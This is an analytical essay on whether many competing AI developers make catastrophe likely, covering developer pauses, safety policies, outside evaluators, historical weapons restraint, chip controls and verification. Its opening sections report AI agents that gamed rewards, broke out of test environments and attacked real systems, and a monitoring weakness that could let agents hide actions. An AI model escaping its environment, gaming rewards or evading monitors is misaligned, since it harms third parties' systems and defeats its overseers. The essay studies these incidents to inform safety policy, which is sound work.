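The agents in these cases were misaligned in the sense used here, because they used means their developers did not intend. They also reached real systems, which counts as deployment even though nobody decided to release them. It is less clear that they were dangerous. Some could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, as skilled human hackers do. But the agents were trying to pass a test, none of them caused a catastrophe, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task.

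The cases therefore give some support to the premise that not every actor will be careful enough. Both companies employ many safety researchers, and both let agents escape through ordinary mistakes such as a wrong setting, an alarm that nobody escalated, and a monitor that did not cover the right tests. The cases are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a more capable agent escaped.

These incidents are also evidence of correlated risk. One contractor built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, and a contractor that works for several developers can pass the same mistake to each of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to share a deeper problem. Both train agents by reinforcement learning, which has a model try many approaches and strengthens those that earn a reward. If a task has a loophole, this training can reward cheating. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more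 common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic tested this explanation in an experiment described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, much as OpenAI's agents had. The same model without that training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause. If it is a major cause, every developer that trains agents this way is exposed to it, so two failures in one summer should not count as independent events, and one good remedy could help all of these developers.

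There is no obvious way to get p, the yearly per-actor risk, from these cases, because they give a failure rate per test run rather than per year of deployment. Anthropic's first search found 6 bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but 4 of the 6 were repeats of one test against the same company, so they are closer to one failure than to four. The models were also running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in its hacking test, it found that adding the normal ChatGPT setup could cut the rate by more than a factor of 100.

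We can't estimate p precisely from the absence of a catastrophe either. Suppose ten developers each ran agents for a year and none caused a catastrophe. Even if each had a yearly risk of 26%, all ten would get through the year 5% of the time, so we could not firmly rule out a risk nearly that high. We also could not rule out a risk of one in a million. In both cases the estimate would apply only to agents like those of 2026.

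Counting incidents also makes developers that search for incidents and disclose them look worse than developers that never search or keep quiet about what they find. Anthropic had incidents to report only because it searched its records, and its first search still missed a case.

It is harder to say whether competition caused any of these failures. Anthropic writes that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and that reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed ones. This sounds rushed, but Anthropic does not say that rivals were the reason. Other lapses look more like oversights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons did not cover the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. A company without competitors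 could have made the same mistake. The record of 2026 is therefore reasonable evidence that developers occasionally lose control of agents, but only weak evidence that more rivals make this more likely.

### Pauses and a shelved release

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted most of this training and its hacking tests, with new monitoring and stricter rules for contractors, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting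 for manual review.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

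At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Of all these decisions, this one comes closest to the restraint that some actor will lack, according to the five-premise argument. The model was finished and could have brought in money, and no public accident had forced OpenAI to shelve it.

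Anthropic had also slowed some of its work before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. In a separate effort that began the same month, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. These are substantial sacrifices for a company with close competitors, though Anthropic is the only source for these accounts.

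The companies therefore do not always race as fast as they can, but their pauses were short and most followed an accident. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about an eighth of the seven months by which Chinese developers have trailed on average, so OpenAI gave up little of that lead. It could have lost more ground to its American rivals, who are almost level with it, but Anthropic was also partly paused in August. For weeks, a shared scare had some of the effect of the common rule in Gan's model, without any agreement.

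Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

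One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last one. The pauses suggest that developers respond to accidents they can see. That would be much less reassuring if later agents became better at hiding what they do, because developers might not notice similar accidents.

### What the written policies allow

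While the companies were pausing in practice, some of their written commitments had weakened. Anthropic had promised in its earlier safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

A promise with this condition would seldom apply today, because the leading American companies are so close in ability that probably none has a significant lead.

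There is a serious case for the change, since a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the most capable systems to careless ones. But developers tend to think of themselves as the careful ones, so each can apply this reasoning to all the others.

The new policy replaces the old promise with published risk reports and public goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, alignment, government policy and safeguards against misuse. Publishing goals makes it easier to see when a company misses them, but missing a goal does not by itself stop development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and continued its work.

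Other developers had earlier written policies that allowed their safeguards to depend on what rivals did. In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that some of its protections would help society only if all the relevant organisations adopted similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether the others did.

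Clauses like these link the developers' risks. Suppose each of four developers has a 10% chance of releasing a system with weak safeguards for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one does so is 34%. If all four have such a clause and always use it, that chance stays the same, but whenever one developer weakens its safeguards, the other three follow. The expected number of developers with weak safeguards therefore rises from 0.4 to about 1.4. Real developers would not always use the clause, and OpenAI's conditions might prevent much of the damage, but one careless company could still raise p at several others that would have preferred to be careful.

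After February, the reported terms of Anthropic's policy did not require it to pause unless it had a significant lead, but it paused some of its training anyway. That is to its credit, but rivals can rely less on a pause that depends on the judgement of the people in charge than on one that a rule requires.

### Appeals for a common pace

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which means arrangements that stop developers from undercutting each other. It thinks these arrangements need governments as well as companies. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading developers asked for pacing across the field. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, and on 31 August the company wrote that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable and effective mechanism as soon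 as possible.

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower progress in the most advanced models. He proposed three steps: first, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them; second, companies would coordinate the pace of development across the industry; and third, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for his company that day.

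The order of the steps makes sense if the main obstacle is distrust. A developer is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals are slowing down too, and evaluators with good access could eventually provide that check. But the first step doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. A company can admit evaluators, follow all their recommendations about monitoring, and still train its next model as quickly as it can.

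On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, to make a board committee responsible for them, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

These undertakings cover oversight and set no limit on the speed of development or the size of a training run. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists other questions the arrangement left open, including who pays the evaluators, how much they can see, and whom they report to. CNBC also quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Such an accord may still raise standards, since a company that signs in public and then refuses to admit an auditor will have to explain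 itself. It offers less protection against an actor that cares little about its reputation, the kind that matters most to the argument from numbers.

All six signatories are American. None of the Chinese developers close behind them signed, nor did Mistral AI in France. All six accepted the general undertaking about an outside auditor, but Amodei and Altman had gone further and promised evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

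### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors and responds to its agents, which outsiders cannot see if they have access only to the model. Apollo Research sells safety products and does evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the facts of the incident support it.

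On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic gives them desks and equipment and encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. They normally cannot see customers' data, exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

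OpenAI took longer, and in the meantime its dealings with evaluators caused a dispute. In the autumn it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI rejected this account. If staff do fear for their jobs, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever access the evaluators have by contract.

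On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators and its choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman had pledged. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access it considers necessary for a particular assessment, which is less than an employee has. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only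 if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He hopes they are a first step towards fulfilling that promise.

The two companies have kept their pledges to different degrees, within about two months of making them. That is quick for an arrangement with so few precedents. The arrangement lets outsiders find failures that a company has missed or would rather not discuss. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The published terms deal mostly with access and publication. An evaluator who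 finds a serious flaw in a training run can report it, but the company still decides whether to stop the run.

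## Have rivals held back dangerous technologies before, and could they do so with AI?

Pledges, pauses and outside evaluators restrain only the companies that accept them. Vinge thought restraint was hopeless because if one party forbade a technology, another would get it. That is partly a claim about how people and governments behave, so it can be tested against the history of other dangerous technologies.

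### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. By most counts around thirty countries have at least explored building a bomb, so most of them stopped.

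Getting the material for a nuclear weapon is harder than designing one. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists, none of whom had worked on weapons, to design a bomb from published information. In under three years they had a design that experts thought would work, but they had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build it with. Making these materials takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive, depend on specialised equipment and are hard to hide.

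Treaties and alliances also did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them and to accept inspections. Many of these countries also rely on American protection. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s and gave it up when the United States threatened to reconsider their alliance. Taiwan ended its own programme in 1988, after a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States and the American government demanded that the work stop.

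Sweden worked on a nuclear bomb for about two decades and could probably have built one. Its officers began to worry that nuclear weapons would use up the money for everything else, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War and the fighting in Angola ended and the government tried to escape its isolation. No other country has made its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Detection only partly worked. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a test, and foreign pressure stopped the test, but South Africa built its bombs anyway and didn't admit to them until 1993.

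All this greatly reduced the number of actors. Twenty-five nuclear states from 1975 to 2026 would have made 1,275 state-years, but the actual total was about 420. If each state had a 0.1% chance a year of using a nuclear weapon or setting one off by accident, the chance of at least one such event would have been 72% in the world Kennedy feared and 34% in the actual one.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be higher. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war or by accident since 1945, a period covering roughly 500 state-years, but even with a yearly risk of 0.6% per state, there would be a 5% chance of such a record. There have also been near-misses. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one of them from exploding. In 1983 a Soviet warning system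 reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

The nuclear record is good evidence that many actors will turn down a weapon they could build, but not that all of them will, since nine countries have nuclear weapons. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which can protect its owner without being launched, an AI agent brings its owner no benefit until someone deploys it.

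### Nearly complete restraint, and single defectors

Human cloning comes closer to complete restraint. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, though no inspectors check fertility clinics for it. Low demand probably explains the restraint better than the bans do. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone who tried to clone people could expect miscarriages and sick children, and infertile couples have other options.

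In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale. But armies had plenty of other ways to disable soldiers, and the ban let them keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had wide support, but it did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments learned the size of the programme only when scientists began to defect ten years later. Some of those scientists had believed the Americans were cheating too. They had no good way to find out, because there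 were no inspections and a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, wanted to kill large numbers of people. In the early 1990s it tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known deaths, partly because its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. It then used the nerve gas sarin to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A treaty would not have deterred the cult, but its incompetence limited the harm. This fits Carlsmith's remark that responsibility tends to go with money and talent. The case would be less reassuring if a later cult could get the skills it lacked from an open-weight model.

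The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. The organisers of an international summit had called such births irresponsible three years earlier, but he defied them with only a small team. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third child was born from the same project, but nobody has publicly confirmed another case, so the norm survived. That outcome is tolerable when the harm is limited to three children, but punishing the person responsible would come too late if the first breach could do irreversible harm.

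### Are the examples chosen to fit?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace argues that people give up valuable technologies more often than pessimists about AI suppose. Her examples include geoengineering, nuclear power, genetically modified food and several kinds of medical research. She also mentions the pause that biologists called in 1974 on certain recombinant DNA experiments, which they resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California. One of her more striking examples is the genetic modification of people. Countries have barely pursued it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

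Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, similarly argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint has been, partly because abandoned technologies leave less of a record than successful ones. In a 2019 study of nuclear arms control, he found that experts who organised themselves could help bring about agreements, which suggests that scientists' warnings can contribute to restraint.

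These examples don't show how often restraint happens, because people found them by looking for restraint. Nobody has listed every dangerous and profitable technology and counted how many of them anyone has built. Some of the examples may not be restraint, because engineers also drop projects that don't work or that cost too much. In many others, most actors held back but some didn't. Nuclear power, for example, is on Grace's list, but about thirty countries run reactors.

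These examples refute the claim that someone always goes ahead with a technology that offers a large advantage. The argument from numbers could still be right, because it requires only that one actor go ahead with AI. It is more useful to ask what the cases of successful restraint had in common.

### What made restraint hold

Restraint seems to depend on five conditions: whether outsiders can see production, whether production needs scarce inputs, whether few suppliers control those inputs, whether the private gain is small, and whether rivals share a fear of the result. The scores below are rough judgements.

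| | Visible production | Scarce inputs | Few suppliers | Small private gain | Shared fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | mostly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Biological weapons | no | no | no | partly | yes |
| Human cloning | no | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Blinding lasers | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Training a frontier AI model | partly | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Running a copied AI model | no | hardly | no | no | partly |

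Rivals held back most completely from cloning and blinding lasers, because few people stood to gain much from them, even though cheating would have been easy. States had a great deal to gain from nuclear weapons, and restraint depended on materials that other states could control. Shared fear did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. Companies and governments expect to gain enormously from AI, so restraint would probably have to depend on controlling the inputs, as it did for nuclear weapons.

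Chips and data centres offer a promising way to enforce limits on AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But ordinary businesses use AI chips all the time, while weapons-grade plutonium has almost no peaceful use. An inspector who finds a data centre therefore still has to learn what it is doing before identifying a violation, whereas a secret store of plutonium is already a violation.

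Algorithms and copied weights are much harder to control. A published algorithm is like the bomb design of the 1960s in that nobody can make people forget it. A copied model is worse in one respect, because the three physicists who produced that design still lacked plutonium, while anyone with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

Fear of advanced AI is growing, but governments don't share it equally. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which quotes him, also quotes President Trump calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

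American chip controls have not fully cut China off from advanced AI chips. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented in other countries could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars China from buying.

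On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on rented computing. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers chips already installed if a data centre starts using them to provide that access.

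Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, rates just under 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on a closely related chip. At that rate, 760 chips could repeat the run in five months. The rule therefore allows training a model like the best open-weight models of late 2024, and mostly affects companies that want to train much larger ones.

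### Checking what a data centre is doing

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to catch cheats. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training that produced those weights, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that the record was accurate.

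Inspectors could probably catch a forbidden training run without checking every chip. If the run used 1% of a country's registered chips, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from that run. The same formula made the risk from ten actors over thirty years look so high, but here the high probability helps the inspectors.

But the calculation works only for chips that inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site and missed secret work in buildings they had no right to enter. A hidden cluster of 760 chips would need around a megawatt, which a large office building might use, so nobody would find it by satellite. Registering chips when they leave the factory would help, but it would have to start before too many unregistered chips were in circulation, and China would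 have to accept it for chips made by its own companies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists six largely independent ways to check large AI projects, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still detect a violation. Engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested much of this equipment, but whistleblowers have already exposed secret weapons programmes in Taiwan and the Soviet Union.

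Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about holding back superintelligence than AI in general. They argue that inspections have worked best when a military project is easy to tell apart from civilian ones and is not integrated into the economy, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. That might be true of a government crash programme, but it is less plausible for the leading companies, which train one general model and sell it to hospitals, banks and armies. The training run for their next commercial model could also be a step towards superintelligence.

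### What each proposal would change

Each of the main proposals for restraint changes a different part of the formula. The table starts from ten actors, each with a 0.1% chance per year of deploying a dangerous agent, and gives the chance that at least one does so within thirty years. The examples are simplified and assume that failures are independent.

| Proposal | Changes | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
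| None | | Ten actors for thirty years | 26% |
| Chip controls | Number of actors | Five of the ten start five years late | 24% |
| Licensing and audits | Per-actor risk | Six of the ten halve their risk | 19% |
| Moratorium | Time | Nobody builds for the first ten years | 18% |
| Single international project | Number of actors | One project and no rivals | 3% |

Chip controls do little here because a five-year delay is short compared with thirty years. Even five years is a generous estimate, since controls that make computing five times as expensive would delay a small actor by only about 14 months. Controls matter more if the leaders use the extra time for safety research. Qian doubts that American leaders would ever feel far enough ahead to do that, because they often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Controls can also make later verification harder, because the United States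 can't easily count chips that it neither designs nor sells. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it wants to build up its own chip industry.

Licensing would require a developer to show that a model was safe before training or releasing it, and audits would check the developer's claims. Both could lower the risk from each developer, even if nobody knew exactly how large that risk was. They would work best on companies that a government can inspect and punish. A secret military project might ignore them. If most of the danger comes from one reckless developer, making the careful companies more careful will not reduce the total risk much.

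A moratorium prevents failures while it lasts, but if the same ten actors then start with the same risk, the next thirty years are as dangerous as they would have been without it. It reduces that later danger only if conditions improve in the meantime. If ten years of safety research halved the per-actor risk, for example, the chance in the table would fall from 18% to about 10%.

A treaty that limits computing also has to cover algorithms. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the original GPT-4 took, and require countries to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Suppose such a limit is a thousandth of what a dangerous agent would need today. If better algorithms kept halving the computing required every eight months, the agent would fit under the limit after about six and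 a half years. The limit would probably slow that progress, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. MIRI's draft would also restrict some research, but inspectors would find ideas much harder to police than chips.

The last row of the table has by far the lowest risk, but it assumes that no rival carries on in secret. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI while its members banned such work everywhere else. A single secret rival with a risk of 1% a year would raise the chance of a dangerous agent from 3% to 28%, slightly worse than with ten open competitors. The consortium would also give great power to whoever ran it.

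In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans wanted inspections to be working before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### The threat of sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruined training runs, then attack power plants and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres.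 Hendrycks and his colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this situation. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities.

This would not change the number of actors or the care each one takes, but states would no longer be free to go ahead when their rivals object. It has one advantage over a treaty, which is that neither side has to trust the other's promises. However, the same possibility is one of Katzke and Futerman's main reasons for thinking that a race could start a war.

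Past sabotage has delayed nuclear programmes without ending them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to threaten the attacker with. The United States and China do, so each would have to be more careful about sabotaging the other's AI projects, and each might doubt that the other would carry out a threat to do so.

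It is also unclear when a state should act. A state can find and bomb a reactor, but a superintelligence project might run in dozens of places and look like a series of ordinary upgrades to a commercial model. Destroying a data centre wouldn't remove copies of a dangerous model's weights stored elsewhere.

The threat of sabotage could easily do more harm than good. The ten actors in the table have a joint risk of failure of about 1% a year. If the threat halved that risk, it would be worthwhile only if it added less than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a war as bad as a failure. Nobody knows how much the threat would change either risk.

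### The United States and China

The more ambitious proposals would need the agreement of the United States and China, which have only recently begun regular talks about AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, their May 2024 meeting in Geneva was a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. New talks grew out of Trump's visit to Xi Jinping in May 2026. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described the September session as the first official one of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that the two sides had met.

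At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi set up a continuing dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue, according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due in November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

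Before that meeting, Bessent listed practical aims, including shared methods for testing advanced models and a direct way to warn of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

The agreement is hard to assess because VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports only that Xi wanted both countries to make sure AI always remains under human control, and mentions no military limits. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that the American government hasn't explained how much human involvement is enough. A commander might have to confirm every strike,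 or might only have to approve a whole operation and leave the rest to software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Ordinary military contacts have gone further. In November 2026, US and Chinese defence officials talked for two days about crisis communication, and a separate group discussed dangerous encounters at sea in Shanghai, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in early December, when Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year. These talks are about ships and aircraft, but they give officers practice in explaining an accident to a suspicious rival.

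The AI channel could be useful even without limits on development, because an American company that catches a dangerous agent now has little reason to warn a Chinese one. Shared testing methods might also lower the risk from each actor in both countries. But a warning helps only if someone receives it, understands it and has the authority to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process".

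The nuclear precedent offers some hope that rivals could limit AI. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, three months after Kennedy's warning, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. But both governments wanted limits in 1963, whereas Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government had tightened its chip controls again three days before he met Xi there.

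## Would one dangerous agent be enough for a catastrophe?

If somebody deploys a dangerous agent, the outcome depends on what it takes to stop it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary island where each resident builds the sea wall in front of their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so one resident's low wall can flood the whole island. If AI is a weakest-link problem like this, the chance of at least one dangerous agent is also the chance of a catastrophe. But society's defences might be able to contain a dangerous agent. It could still do some harm, but it would have to defeat everyone else to take over.

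The number of agents has opposite effects in the two cases. Suppose all agents are equally powerful and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. In the contest, humanity loses only if at least half of them are misaligned.

| | One agent | Ten independent agents | Ten agents with the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: one misaligned agent is enough | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| Contest: at least half must be misaligned | 10% | 0.2% | 10% |

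If each agent has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, and one misaligned agent is enough for a catastrophe, going from one agent to ten raises the risk from 10% to 65%. If safe agents can prevent a catastrophe whenever they outnumber the misaligned ones, the same change cuts the risk to about 0.2%, because they nearly always do. If all ten agents have the same flaws, they are either all safe or all misaligned, so the risk stays at 10% in both cases.

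### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that one could have been made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. Even if the United States had banned nuclear physics, scientists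 elsewhere would have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's more optimistic version of what follows, many cities are destroyed, and governments then confiscate glass and batteries and watch everyone constantly.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the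 hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

A single bomb destroys one city, so even easy nukes are not strictly a weakest-link problem. If each attack killed 1% of the people then alive, it would take about 16 attacks to kill 15%. If attacks were rare, the chance of at least one would be much higher than the chance of devastation. It would be the right estimate of that chance only if one attack could do all the damage.

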